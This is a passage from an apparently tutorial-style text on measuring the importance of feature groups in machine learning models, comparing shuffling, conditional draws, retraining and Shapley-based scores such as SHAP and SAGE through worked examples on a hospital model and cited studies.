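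A smaller simulation shows how shuffling can make an irrelevant feature appear important in a forest. The outcome was x₁ plus a little noise, and x₂ was irrelevant but had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. Nearly all 200 training points therefore lay close to a diagonal line, with both features low or both high. Shuffling x₂ spreads the points over the whole square, including the empty corner where x₁ is low and x₂ is high. A tree predicts by averaging nearby training outcomes, and for a point in that corner it may average points where both features are low or points where both are high. If it averages the high points, its prediction is far too high. This raises the forest's error, so x₂ appears important.

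Neural networks' errors are less predictable. Networks trained on different samples made similar predictions near the diagonal but widely different ones in the empty corners, and these unstable predictions also raise the loss after a shuffle. Hooker and Mentch conclude that serious bias requires both correlated features and a flexible learning algorithm, a combination they describe as very common.

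Hooker and Mentch then compared shuffling with a form of retraining, using a random forest that predicted the logarithm of the number of hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. For retraining, they shuffled one feature in the training data, trained a new forest, and measured the loss in accuracy. Many features ranked similarly under both methods, but temperature ranked high after ordinary shuffling and quite low after retraining. An analyst choosing features by the scores from ordinary shuffling might have kept temperature and discarded the year, which could have harmed later analysis.

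The bicycle data can't show how much of this disagreement comes from extrapolation. Because the forest uses temperature, temperature would score highly after a shuffle even if the forest made sensible predictions for every combination of inputs. A new forest can get much of the same information from features such as month and season. The simulations are stronger evidence of extrapolation, because the true function is known and the linear models provide a comparison.

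### Shuffling, dropping and relearning in a linear model

For linear regression, Hooker and Mentch derive what each method measures. In the table, β is a feature's coefficient, and a feature's *unexplained variance* is the part of its variance that the other features can't predict. The table gives the rise in squared error per case in a large sample, with a row for constant replacement added. The last column is for a feature with coefficient 1, variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9 with one other feature, so its unexplained variance is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

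| Method | Rise in squared error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Replace with the mean | β² × variance | 1 |
| Shuffle | 2β² × variance | 2 |
| Replace with one conditional draw | 2β² × unexplained variance | 0.38 |
| Drop the feature and retrain | β² × unexplained variance | 0.19 |
| Shuffle the feature and retrain | β² × unexplained variance | 0.19 |

The shuffled score doesn't depend on correlation, so the linear models in the simulation kept the same ranking. Scores from conditional draws fall as correlation rises, as scores from retraining do.

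The last row differs from the theorem in the 2019 paper, which puts the score for shuffling and retraining at twice the score for dropping. The factor of two looks like a mistake, because a shuffled column carries no information. The retrained model therefore gives it a coefficient close to zero and predicts almost exactly what it would without the column. The paper's proof relies on this fact.

The paper appeared in a journal in 2021 with a new title and a third author, Siyu Zhou. That version, *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019; journal version 2021), recommends conditional draws or retraining, and ideally both. Doing both would mean replacing the feature with conditional draws in the training data and then fitting a new model, which the paper calls essentially the gold standard.

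### Why one conditional draw doubles the score

The factor of two for conditional draws isn't limited to linear models. It applies to any best possible predictor under squared error. As before, let m be the best prediction with all features and r the best prediction without the group. Let m* be the prediction after the analyst replaces the group with one conditional draw. Then

Y − m* = (Y − m) + (m − r) − (m* − r)

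Among cases with the same features outside the group, m and m* are independent and have the same distribution, with an average of r. The cross terms therefore vanish when we square and average:

E[(Y − m*)²] = E[(Y − m)²] + E[(m − r)²] + E[(m* − r)²]

The last two terms both equal the group's population importance. One measures the information the model has lost, and the other measures the noise the random draw has added to the prediction.

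Averaging removes the noise. If the analyst makes K draws for each case and averages the K predictions before calculating the loss, the last term shrinks to 1/K of its size, and

expected score = (1 + 1/K) × population importance

Suppose the laboratory results have a population importance of 0.6 squared days for predicting length of stay. One draw gives an expected score of 1.2. Averaging the predictions before calculating the loss lowers it to 0.66 with ten draws and 0.606 with a hundred. Calculating the loss for each of the hundred draws and then averaging the losses would still give 1.2.

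Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove this result for well-estimated models and draws, and suggest multiplying the score by K/(K + 1) to remove the bias at any K. They point out that the 2021 paper wrongly equated the scores for dropping a feature and for replacing it with a conditional draw. The correction doesn't change the ranking of groups if every group gets the same number of draws, but it matters when comparing a conditional score with a LOGO score, because one may be twice the other only because the methods differ.

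Conditional draws can also be more reliable than retraining for a feature that adds nothing to the others. If the model has learned to ignore the feature, the feature's score is zero however bad the draws are. If the draws are accurate, the altered cases are statistically the same as real ones, so the expected score is zero even when the model wrongly uses the feature. Reyero Lobo and colleagues call this *double robustness*. Retraining lacks this protection because its score is zero only if the excess errors of two separate models cancel. For linear models with normally distributed features and n training cases, the average error of the score shrinks in proportion to 1/n² with conditional draws and 1/n with retraining.

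### When grouping solves the problem

Grouping prevents extrapolation if the features inside the group are independent of those outside it. A joint shuffle then preserves every relation among the features, so the population could have produced any of the new cases. The shuffled values are also correct conditional draws, because the group's distribution doesn't depend on the other features.

In the ten-feature simulation, shuffling x₁ alone separates it from x₂ and creates impossible pairs, but shuffling the two together doesn't. With the true function as the model, the pair would score about 0.63, well above the 0.375 for x₁₀, the strongest single feature. Replacing x₁ or x₂ individually with conditional draws would give each a score of only about 0.03, because the other feature supplies most of the same information. Hooker and Mentch note that no score for a single feature can recover the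 joint figure. They consider the most reliable check for this kind of overlap to be removing or shuffling pairs together and then retraining.

In the hospital example, a joint shuffle keeps each set of laboratory results intact, but it can still attach results from intensive care to notes about a sprained ankle. Large groups defined by their source, such as tests and notes, are often strongly related because they describe the same illness. Merging the two groups would prevent these impossible combinations, but a single score for both couldn't help the hospital decide whether to keep paying for the blood tests.

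Au and colleagues recommend shuffling when groups are distinct and almost uncorrelated, because it takes less computation, and retraining when groups are correlated. Their results support this advice. The independent group's GPFI of 1.75 was somewhat less than twice its LOGO score of 1.01, which is roughly the relation that theory predicts. The scores for the two copies did not follow this relation.

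### Newer ways to restrict the replacements

In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) propose three ways to keep replacement values close to the data. They point out that even shuffling residuals can create impossible values. If a feature ranges from 0 to 1, adding a residual of 0.1 to a predicted value of 0.95 gives 1.05, which is out of range.

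Their first proposal is to convert each feature to a normal distribution before shuffling the residuals, so that its median becomes 0 and its 97.5th percentile becomes 1.96. The analyst then converts the shuffled values back, which keeps them within the observed range. The new cases have the same distribution as the original ones if the converted features follow a multivariate normal distribution, an assumption known as a *Gaussian copula*. A U-shaped relation between two features would violate this assumption.

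The second proposal uses the same conversion but replaces the values with *knockoffs*, synthetic features that imitate the correlations among the real ones and are generated without using the outcome. The third divides a feature's range into small intervals and measures how much the prediction changes when the feature moves from one end of its interval to the other, so no case moves far from its original position. Borgonovo and colleagues compute two scores from these changes, one based on their squared size and the other on the squared slope.

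They tested all three on the ten-feature simulation, with 2,000 cases and 50 repetitions. When the correlation between x₁ and x₂ rises from 0 to 0.9, the correct conditional score for each falls from 0.167 to 0.033. With ordinary shuffling, their scores instead stayed near the original level in linear models and neural networks, and rose in random forests. Both methods based on the normal conversion came close to the correct values for linear models and neural networks, but their results for forests varied more. The interval methods did worse. The score based on squared changes was far from the correct values, and the one based on slopes was the same for x₁ and x₂ as for x₃, x₄ and x₅, as though x₁ and x₂ were independent.

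The effect was much larger in data on 506 areas of Boston, where the models predicted house values from 13 features. One model, a linear regression that included products of pairs of features, explained 92 per cent of the variance in the test data. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised its squared error by about 220, more than two and a half times the variance of house values. The increase was 0.72 when residuals were shuffled after the normal conversion, and 54 with knockoffs. For the crime rate, the increase was about 95 with ordinary shuffling and 0.65 with shuffled residuals.

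Some of this fall is expected, because a conditional score leaves out information that other features share. But this redundancy can't explain why shuffling made the model so much worse than a constant prediction. Borgonovo and colleagues also compared the distributions of the predictions and found that ordinary shuffling produced many extreme values, most of which disappeared under the first method. The regression was probably especially vulnerable because it included products of features, and an unusual pair of values can make a product very large. The random forest's scores changed much less.

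SHAP had the same problem with this regression. One house had a value of 8.8 and a predicted value of 6.0 (in thousands of dollars), but SHAP attributed 448 to the property tax rate. Some of the altered inputs SHAP used had led to predictions as low as −1,000.

### When re-scoring is the right method

Retraining avoids extrapolation, but it can't replace re-scoring in an audit, as the postcode example showed. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici make the same point in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*. They call the score from retraining *algorithm reliance* because the full and reduced models share only the learning algorithm.

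Their own measure, model reliance, is a ratio:

model reliance = (expected loss after shuffling) / (expected loss on the original data)

A ratio of 1 means shuffling the group doesn't change the loss, and a ratio of 2 means it doubles the loss. To avoid depending on one random shuffle, the analyst can combine each case with the group's values from every other case and average the losses.

Hooker and colleagues accept the distinction. They want to study the relationship that a learning algorithm tries to estimate, and contrast this with a "model audit", which summarises one fixed model. An analyst can therefore agree with their criticism of shuffling as an estimate of population importance and still shuffle inputs to examine a deployed model.

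The auditor still has to choose how to replace the postcodes. With conditional draws, the score is zero even though model A relies on postcodes. Neighbourhood income carries the same information, so any postcode that is plausible given a patient's neighbourhood income leads to the same prediction. Shuffling the postcodes gives a score above zero, but the size of the score depends partly on predictions for combinations of postcode and income that don't occur.

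Those predictions matter if the combinations could arise in use. Hospitals sometimes attach test results to the wrong patient, and a joint shuffle imitates that error well. If a laboratory system fails and the software fills in average values, constant replacement measures the relevant loss. If neither fault is likely, a high score that comes mainly from impossible combinations is weak evidence of how the model will perform.

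Equally accurate models can differ in how much they rely on a group, so Fisher, Rudin and Dominici also define *model class reliance* as the lowest and highest reliance among all models of a chosen type whose loss is close to the best. If the highest value is low, no accurate model of that type relies much on the group, and if the lowest value is high, all of them rely on it heavily.

They applied the idea to COMPAS, a proprietary system that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. Since they could not examine the system itself, they studied a broad class of models that predicted its scores from public criminal records. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in the COMPAS score. To reach this conclusion, they assumed that at least one accurate model in the class relied on these features as much as COMPAS did.

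## How does SHAP give credit to a group?

The scores described so far compare a situation with the group to one without it. In the hospital example, clinical notes reduce the loss by 0.12 on their own, but by only 0.05 when demographics and laboratory results are already available. The *Shapley value* averages such figures into a single score. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to share the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, treats features as the players and one prediction as the proceeds.

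### The Shapley value of two groups

Suppose the players join the game one at a time, in random order. Each player receives the amount by which its arrival raises the value of the set of players already present. A player's Shapley value is the average amount it receives over all possible orders. With k players, the Shapley value of player G is

φ(G) = Σ_S [|S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k!] × [v(S ∪ G) − v(S)]

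The sum runs over every set S of players that doesn't include G, and |S| is the number of players in S. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the players in S join before G.

In a game with two players, the hospital's demographics and laboratory results form one group, called "records", and the notes form the other. From the earlier figures, v(records) = 0.15, v(notes) = 0.12 and v(both) = 0.20.

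| Order | Records receive | Notes receive |
|---|---|---|
| Records first | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Notes first | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.115 | 0.085 |

The two Shapley values add up to 0.20, the value of both groups together. The leave-one-group-out figures, 0.08 and 0.05, add up to only 0.13, because they leave out the 0.07 that either group could supply. The leave-one-group-in figures, 0.15 and 0.12, add up to 0.27, because they count the 0.07 twice. The Shapley value gives half of that amount to each group.

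### One prediction or overall performance

In SHAP, v(S) is the expected prediction for one case when only the features in S are known. The scores add up to the difference between the model's prediction for that case and its average prediction. If the average predicted risk of readmission is 15 per cent and a patient's predicted risk is 27 per cent, SHAP divides the 12 percentage points among the features.

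SAGE uses the same formula to divide v_f(D), the amount by which the model's predictions reduce the expected loss. Covert and colleagues show that a feature's SAGE value is the average, over all cases, of its SHAP values for the loss on each case. For one case with outcome y, the value of a feature set S is the loss of the average prediction minus the loss of the prediction that uses only S.

The difference matters when a model has learned noise. Suppose the outcome has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the model predicts +1 or −1 according to an unrelated coin toss. SHAP measures how far the coin moves each prediction, so the coin's SHAP value is always +1 or −1, and its average size is 1. SAGE measures how much the coin reduces the model's expected squared error. That error is 2, whereas always predicting 0 would give an error of 1, so the coin's SAGE value is −1.

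### How to fill in the absent features

To calculate the expected prediction when only some features are known, the analyst must average over values of the others. The *interventional* version draws these values from the data without regard to the known features, much as shuffling does. The *conditional* version draws values that are plausible given the known features. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) explains that the interventional version gets its name because the replacement acts like an intervention that makes the known and unknown features independent.

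The two versions can give different results for model B, the earlier hospital model that uses neighbourhood income but not postcodes, even though income and postcodes carry the same information. Suppose a patient's neighbourhood income raises the predicted risk by 4 percentage points above the average.

| Version | Income known | Postcode known | Both known | SHAP value of income | SHAP value of postcode |
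|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Conditional | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The conditional version would give the same scores for model A, which relies on postcodes instead of income, so an auditor who wants to tell the models apart needs the interventional version. However, the interventional version can feed the model combinations of inputs that don't occur, which is how SHAP attributed 448 to a property tax rate in the Boston data.

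If income and postcode form one group, both versions give that group 4 points. The two versions give the same group scores whenever the groups are independent of one another, because knowing one group's values then doesn't change which values are plausible for the rest.

SAGE uses both versions. Covert and colleagues define it with conditional draws but estimate it with draws that ignore the known features. They note that this makes the estimates reflect the model's mechanism more and the information in the features less.

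Another option is to replace the values of absent features with those from a single reference case, or baseline. In *Interpretation with baseline shapley value for feature groups on tree models*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use this method to score groups in decision trees and random forests. As with constant replacement, the scores depend on the baseline.

### Adding up the scores of single features

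The simplest way to score a group is to add up the SHAP values of its features. For a single prediction, the group totals still sum to the difference between that prediction and the average prediction.

A score for a whole dataset requires another step. Signed SHAP values are positive for some cases and negative for others, and their total over all features averages to zero across the data. Analysts therefore usually take absolute values before averaging over cases, and they can do so before or after adding up the features:

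sum first = average over cases of |Σ_j φ_j|

absolute values first = average over cases of Σ_j |φ_j|

Here φ_j is the SHAP value of feature j for one case, and j runs over the features in the group. Suppose the group contains two laboratory results, one that raises a patient's predicted risk by 3 points and one that lowers it by 3. Summing first gives |3 − 3| = 0, which is the group's net effect on this prediction. Taking absolute values first gives 3 + 3 = 6, which is the total size of the two effects regardless of direction.

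Taking absolute values before adding always gives a score at least as high as adding first. It favours large groups, because many small contributions can add up to a high score even when they largely cancel in the actual predictions. Suppose the notes enter the model as 100 features, each of which randomly adds or subtracts 0.1 points for each patient, while age alone adds or subtracts 2 points.

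| Group | Absolute values first | Sum first | Mean per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes (100 features) | 10 | about 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Age (1 feature) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The notes score five times as high as age if the analyst takes absolute values before summing, but less than half as high as age if the analyst sums first.

Dividing by the number of features, as in the last column, removes the advantage of size, but adding features that have no effect on any prediction then lowers a group's score. A group with one feature worth 2 and 19 worth nothing would average 0.1, the same as the notes. *GRASP* (2026), a method for selecting groups of patient features, averages the features' mean absolute SHAP values in this way and penalises groups with low averages more heavily.

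A low score alone doesn't justify removing a feature. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) gives a guarantee for discarding features with small average SHAP values, but only if the analyst averages over both real cases and cases with suitably scrambled columns. According to the paper, there are better methods for choosing which features to eliminate.

### Treating the group as one player

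An analyst can treat each group as a single player instead of adding up feature scores. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) applies the Shapley formula directly to groups, with v(S) as the expected prediction when all features in the groups in S are known. The laboratory results are then either all known or all unknown. Other authors call this a *quotient game*, a term also used in *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (2023).

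Jullum and colleagues demonstrated the method on car insurance data with 10,302 records. A random forest used 23 features to predict whether a customer would make a claim, and its average predicted probability was 0.273. They divided the features into three groups: personal information, track record and car information. For a 60-year-old doctor with a red sports car and three recent claims, personal information lowered the predicted probability, while track record and, to a lesser extent, car information raised it. For a 37-year-old father whose licence had been revoked, track record raised it by a large amount.

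The sign of each group's score shows whether the group raised or lowered the prediction. To score a group over the whole dataset, the analyst can average the absolute values of its scores. Features with opposing effects within a group can't inflate this average, because the analyst never calculates their separate scores.

The method is also practical when there are too many features to score separately. In *Efficient and simple prediction explanations with groupShapley*, Jullum and colleagues predicted inflammatory bowel disease from gene activity. Their data contained 22,283 gene measurements for each of 127 patients, and most individual SHAP values would probably have been close to zero. They grouped the genes into predefined sets and calculated scores for the 23 sets that contained genes used by the fitted model.

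### When addition and the player score agree

The two group scores often differ even before the analyst takes absolute values. To see why, we can write the value function as a sum of terms, one for each set of players. A term contributes only when all its players are present. Game theorists call these terms *dividends*, and the Shapley value divides each one equally among its players.

Suppose three independent features each have a mean of 0, and the model multiplies them:

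f(x) = x₁ × x₂ × x₃

For the case (1, 2, 3), the prediction is 6. If any feature is unknown, the expected prediction is 0, so the only dividend is a three-way term worth 6. SHAP splits it equally, giving each feature a value of 2. If x₁ and x₂ belong to group A and x₃ belongs to group B, adding the feature values gives A a score of 4 and B a score of 2. If the groups are the players instead, they split the 6 equally and each gets 3.

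The difference disappears for an interaction between one feature in A and one in B. Addition gives each group half, and so does the player score. Terms whose features all belong to one group also cause no difference, because that group gets the whole amount either way. In general, if a term involves t features from m groups, and q of the features belong to group A, then

A's share by addition = q/t

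A's share as a player = 1/m

Au and colleagues derive this cancellation for loss-based scores. They suggest using the difference between the two scores to measure higher-order interactions between groups. But a difference of zero doesn't rule out these interactions. Both methods split a four-way term equally between two groups when two of its features come from each group, and positive and negative differences from several terms can offset one another.

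Correlation can produce the same disagreement without any interaction in the model. Suppose x₁, x₂ and x₃ are exact copies, the model outputs x₃, and its prediction is 6 points above the average. In the conditional version, knowing any one feature is enough to predict the 6, so each feature gets 2 points. A again gets 4 points when its features' credits are added and 3 when it is treated as a single player.

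Jullum and colleagues prove that the conditional scores agree if the model is a sum of functions, one for each group, and the groups are independent. For interventional scores, the first condition is enough, because the replacement values don't reflect any correlation between known and unknown features.

In their simulations with ten normally distributed features, the difference between the scores grew with correlation and tended to be larger with three groups of features than with five. Adding products of two features from different groups to a linear model made no noticeable difference, as expected from the algebra.

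When they added curved two-feature interactions between groups to a non-linear model, the scores differed considerably even for independent features. Exact scores should have agreed, because each term involved only two features. The discrepancy presumably comes from using 1,000 random draws to approximate each expected prediction.

The same choice arises outside feature importance. Khani and Assent (2026), in *Closed-Form Predicate-Level Shapley Attribution for Sliding-Window Aggregates*, divide the averages and variances of streaming data among groups of data rows. They add up the Shapley values of the rows in each group and measure how much this sum differs from the value the group would get as one player.

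### Other definitions of a group score

Xu and colleagues treat the group of interest as a single player and every other feature as a separate player. Repeating this for each group produces scores from different games, so they need not add up to the total. For example, suppose a four-way term is worth 6 and involves two features from each of two groups. Each game has three players, and the 6 is divided equally among them, so each group gets 2 and the two group scores add up to 4 instead of 6.

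In *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, Kępczyński and Skibski (2025) propose removing a group's members one at a time. Just before removing each member, they calculate its Shapley value in the game that remains, and then they add up these values. The order of removal doesn't affect the total, which they call the *Union Shapley value*.

In their example, players A and B produce one unit of value when both are present, and so do C and D. No other combination produces anything extra. The table compares the pair A and B with the pair A and C and includes their ablation scores.

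| Score | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the pair from the full set (LOGO) | 1 | 2 |
| Use the pair alone (LOGI) | 1 | 0 |
| Add the Shapley values | 1 | 1 |
| Treat the pair as one player | 1 | 1 |
| Union Shapley value | 0.5 | 1 |

Removing A and C destroys both units, whereas removing A and B destroys only one. Neither of the usual Shapley scores reflects this difference. The Union Shapley value does, because B is worth nothing once A is removed, while C is still worth half a unit. An analyst using SHAP scores to find the pair whose removal would do the most damage could therefore choose the wrong pair, even if the software calculates the scores accurately.

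An analyst who wants scores for both groups and their members can use the *Owen value*, which first divides the total among groups and then divides each group's share among its features. In the three-feature product, group A gets 3, so x₁ and x₂ get 1.5 each, while x₃ gets 3. The feature scores now add up to the player scores, but features with identical roles in the product no longer get equal credit.

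### Shapley values for loss

The analyst can measure how much groups contribute to performance by making each group a player and using loss to define v. Au and colleagues call the result *grouped Shapley importance* and describe two versions. In the retraining version, v(S) is the LOGI score of all the groups in S together. The permutation version uses the GOPFI score instead. SAGE can also treat groups as players, with v_f as the value function.

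Permutation scores and SAGE values can have different scales. If the groups are independent and contribute additively to the best possible predictor, a group's permutation score under squared error is twice its SAGE value, for the same reason that a single conditional draw doubles a score.

A Shapley value for loss is also a weighted average of leave-out scores. Verdinelli and Wasserman show this for single features and extend it to groups. Each difference v(S ∪ G) − v(S) is the rise in loss when the analyst removes G from a *submodel*, a smaller model that contains only S and G.

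To calculate this for three separate groups in the hospital example, let v be 0.04 for demographics alone, 0.13 for laboratory results alone, 0.13 for demographics with notes, and 0.18 for laboratory results with notes. The other figures stay the same. The scores for the notes are then:

| Other groups in the submodel | Leave-out score of the notes | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 1/3 |
| Demographics | 0.13 − 0.04 = 0.09 | 1/6 |
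| Laboratory results | 0.18 − 0.13 = 0.05 | 1/6 |
| Both | 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05 | 1/3 |

The weighted average for the notes is 0.08. The same calculation gives 0.095 for laboratory results and 0.025 for demographics, so the three scores again add up to 0.20. The notes scored 0.085 when the other two groups were treated as a single player. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) warn in *Dimensions of Power* that scores from different divisions into groups are not directly comparable, because changing the division changes the game.

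Covert and colleagues also interpret Shapley values as the best additive approximation to the value function, in a weighted least-squares sense, among scores that add up to the correct total. With three groups, all six partial sets have equal weight. But even the best approximation may be poor. Here it gives 0.08 for the notes alone, whose actual value is 0.12, and 0.12 for demographics with laboratory results, whose actual value is 0.15.

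### The axioms

Much of the appeal of Shapley values comes from a theorem that they are the only scores with four properties, or *axioms*. For groups, these are:

- **Efficiency:** The scores add up to the value of all the groups together, measured from the value with no groups.
- **Symmetry:** Two groups get the same score if they add the same amount to every set of other groups.
- **Null player:** A group gets zero if it adds nothing to any set of other groups.
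- **Linearity:** If one value function is a weighted sum of others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

Linearity allows an analyst to average SHAP values for the loss to get SAGE values. Symmetry applies to whole groups, so a single feature and a group of a hundred get equal scores if they contribute equally.

Leave-one-group-out scores satisfy every axiom except efficiency. Naudot and colleagues give an example in which three players together produce a value of 1, and any smaller group produces nothing. Removing any one player loses the whole value, so each has a leave-out score of 1, and the scores add up to 3. The Shapley value gives each player one third.

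However, a player's leave-out score equals the change in value when that player leaves the full set. Naudot and colleagues call this property *quantitative counterfactuality*, and Shapley values lack it. No score can always satisfy both this property and efficiency, because the changes don't generally add up to the total. An analyst has to decide which one matters for the task.

### The dispute over the axioms

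Verdinelli and Wasserman argue that axioms for sharing the proceeds of a game are a poor basis for measuring feature importance. They question why a score should depend on every submodel when most submodels predict badly. In the hospital example, a third of the weight in the notes' score goes to a model that uses only the notes, even if the hospital would never consider such a model. Verdinelli and Wasserman also see no reason why importance should be additive when features interact.

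They also object that Shapley values are harder to interpret than leave-out scores. A leave-out score of 7.2 means that the loss rises by 7.2 without the feature. A Shapley value of 7.2 means that adding the feature gives an average gain of 7.2 when features are added in random order, but few practical decisions involve adding features that way.

They also argue that Shapley values do not solve the problem of correlated features. Suppose ten features are exact copies with variance 1, and the outcome is β times the first feature plus noise. The first feature's leave-out score is 0 and its Shapley value is β²/10, so both understate how strongly the formula depends on it.

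Now suppose that the first feature has a coefficient of 0 and the other nine have coefficients of 1. Together the ten copies explain a variance of 9² = 81, and each gets an equal Shapley value of 8.1. The first feature therefore gets a tenth of the credit, although the formula doesn't use it. Verdinelli and Wasserman give each feature's value as γ²d², where γ is the common coefficient and d is the number of features. That would be 100 here, which can't be right because it is more than all ten features explain together.

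Verdinelli and Wasserman propose three axioms. A feature's importance should be zero exactly when the best predictor doesn't depend on it, it shouldn't depend on correlation with other features, and in a linear model it should equal the squared coefficient. One measure that satisfies all three is the leave-out score the feature would have if it were independent of the others, divided by the feature's variance. But estimating this score brings back the extrapolation problem, so they recommend the leave-out score divided by the feature's unpredictable variance. They advise against Shapley values for general use, with a possible exception for computer experiments, where the user controls how the inputs vary. They also sketch a modified Shapley value that gives more weight to accurate submodels in which the feature is nearly independent of the others.

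Covert and colleagues defend using all submodels. Comparing only with the full model can miss information that two features share, and comparing only with the empty model can miss features that are useful together. Averaging over all sets accounts for both. On this view, the equal scores for the ten copies are a strength, because the copies carry equal information.

The objection about unused features therefore depends on what the score is for. Equal credit is reasonable if importance means how much information a feature carries about the outcome, but misleading if it means how much a particular formula uses the feature. The criticism of submodels is harder to answer when the hospital has a specific decision to make, such as whether to stop processing notes. The relevant figure is then the 0.05 it would lose, which the Shapley value of 0.08 overstates.

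Shapley values are more useful than leave-one-group-out scores for dividing credit. Suppose three departments supply the hospital's data and will share a bonus according to their contributions to the model. The leave-one-group-out scores are 0.07 for laboratory results, 0.05 for notes and 0.02 for demographics, which leaves 0.06 of the total 0.20 unassigned. If two departments supplied identical data, each would get nothing under this method, however useful the data was. Shapley values add up to the full 0.20 and would give those two departments equal shares.

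## Why do ablation and SHAP disagree when groups overlap or interact?

The case of two departments with identical data is easier to analyse with a formula for the outcome. Let U and V be independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and let

Y = 2U + V + noise

Groups 1 and 2 both record U exactly, and group 3 records V. With squared error, knowing U from either or both of its groups lowers the expected loss by 2² = 4, and knowing V lowers it by 1.

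| Score | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOGO | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| LOGI | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Shapley value for loss | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Group 1 has a Shapley value of 2 because it adds 4 in the half of all orders where it joins before group 2 and 0 in the half where it joins after. Group 3 scores 1 on every row but ranks first by LOGO and last by the other two scores. Better models wouldn't remove the disagreement, because the table already assumes the best possible predictors.

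The hospital could stop paying either one of the laboratories without losing any accuracy. But removing both groups raises the loss by 4, which the LOGO row does not show.

### Equally accurate models with different SHAP values

The scores in the table don't depend on any particular model, but SHAP values do. All linear models that give group 3 a weight of 1 and split a total weight of 2 between the two copies make the same predictions on real data, and those predictions are the best possible. The table compares three of these models, with SHAP values for a case where U = 1. Each pair of numbers refers to groups 1 and 2.

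| Weights | Interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP | Rise in loss when shuffled separately | Rise in loss when shuffled together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 8 and 0 | 8 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 8 |
| 5 and −3 | 5 and −3 | 1 and 1 | 50 and 18 | 8 |

Different weights can fit the data equally well, so the result depends on the learning algorithm. Ridge regression divides the weight equally, as it did with the copied feature earlier. Lasso regression penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is the same for 2 and 0 as for 1 and 1, so the split may depend on details of the software. If the copies are slightly imperfect, random noise in the training data can determine which one gets more weight. Two analysts could therefore fit equally accurate models to similar data and report very different SHAP values for the same laboratory.

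*Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) shows, as Hooker and Mentch did for linear models, that correlation lowers importance scores computed by retraining but not those computed by shuffling. A group can thus have a LOGO score of zero and large SHAP values even when both are calculated correctly.

### The two-group identity

When there are only two groups, a short formula gives the size of the disagreement. The LOGI score of group 1 is v(1), and its LOGO score is v(1 and 2) − v(2). Subtracting the second from the first gives

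LOGI − LOGO = v(1) + v(2) − v(1 and 2)

Swapping the groups leaves the right side unchanged, so the gap is the same for both groups. For the two copies of U, the gap is 4 + 4 − 4 = 4.

With two groups, the loss-based Shapley value is the average of the LOGI and LOGO scores. A group joins first in half of the orders, which gives its LOGI score, and second in the other half, which gives its LOGO score. Each ablation score therefore differs from the Shapley value by half the gap between the two scores.

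A positive gap indicates redundancy, because the groups together explain less than the sum of what each explains alone. With squared error, this can happen only if the groups are dependent. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) proves that the gap is zero if the groups are independent and the best predictor is a sum of two functions, one for each group.

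Interaction makes the gap negative. Let Z and W be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let Y = ZW. Knowing Z alone doesn't help predict Y, because the average of Y is 0 for every value of Z. The same is true of W, so both LOGI scores are 0. Together the two groups explain all of Y's variance, which is 1, and removing either one loses all of it.

| Score | Z | W | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
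| LOGI | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value for loss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| LOGO | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The LOGO scores here add up to twice the total because each includes the whole interaction, whereas with copies they added up to less than the total.

Estimated LOGI scores for interacting features can be far from zero. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, simulated outcomes made only of such products, with 10 or 50 features, and trained a model on each feature alone. The sum of the absolute scores, divided by the outcome's variance, should have been 0. It averaged about 0.07 and 0.32 for two pretrained models that read the training cases as context, but between 1.7 and 6.5 for three kinds of boosted trees. The trees reused hyperparameters chosen for the full feature set, which may have made the single-feature models overfit.

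### Unique and shared parts

Statisticians had long before divided the explained variance of linear regressions in a similar way, using a method called *variance partitioning* or *commonality analysis*. With two groups, the method splits the explained variance into a part unique to group 1, a part unique to group 2, and a part they share. The unique parts are the LOGO scores, and the shared part is the gap. A group's LOGI score is its unique part plus the whole shared part, and its Shapley value is its unique part plus half of the shared part.

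Three groups produce seven parts. For the hospital, the 0.20 by which all three groups reduce the loss divides as follows:

| Groups | Part |
|---|---|
| Demographics only | 0.02 |
| Laboratory results only | 0.07 |
| Notes only | 0.05 |
| Demographics and laboratory results | −0.01 |
| Demographics and notes | 0.00 |
| Laboratory results and notes | 0.04 |
| All three | 0.03 |

The 0.04 for laboratory results and notes comes from two leave-out scores. Adding notes to demographics reduces the loss by 0.09, but by only 0.05 if laboratory results are also present. Laboratory results therefore replace 0.04 of what the notes would otherwise contribute.

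All three scores for the notes follow from the table. LOGO counts only the unique part, 0.05. LOGI counts every part that involves the notes: 0.05 + 0.00 + 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.12. The Shapley value divides each shared part equally among the groups that share it, which gives 0.05 + 0.00 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.08.

One part in the table is negative because demographics are slightly more useful with laboratory results than without them. Adding demographics to the notes reduces the loss by 0.01, but adding them to the notes and laboratory results together reduces it by 0.02. A "shared" part is the information the groups share minus any benefit of combining them, so it is negative when the benefit is larger.

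### Negative gaps without interaction

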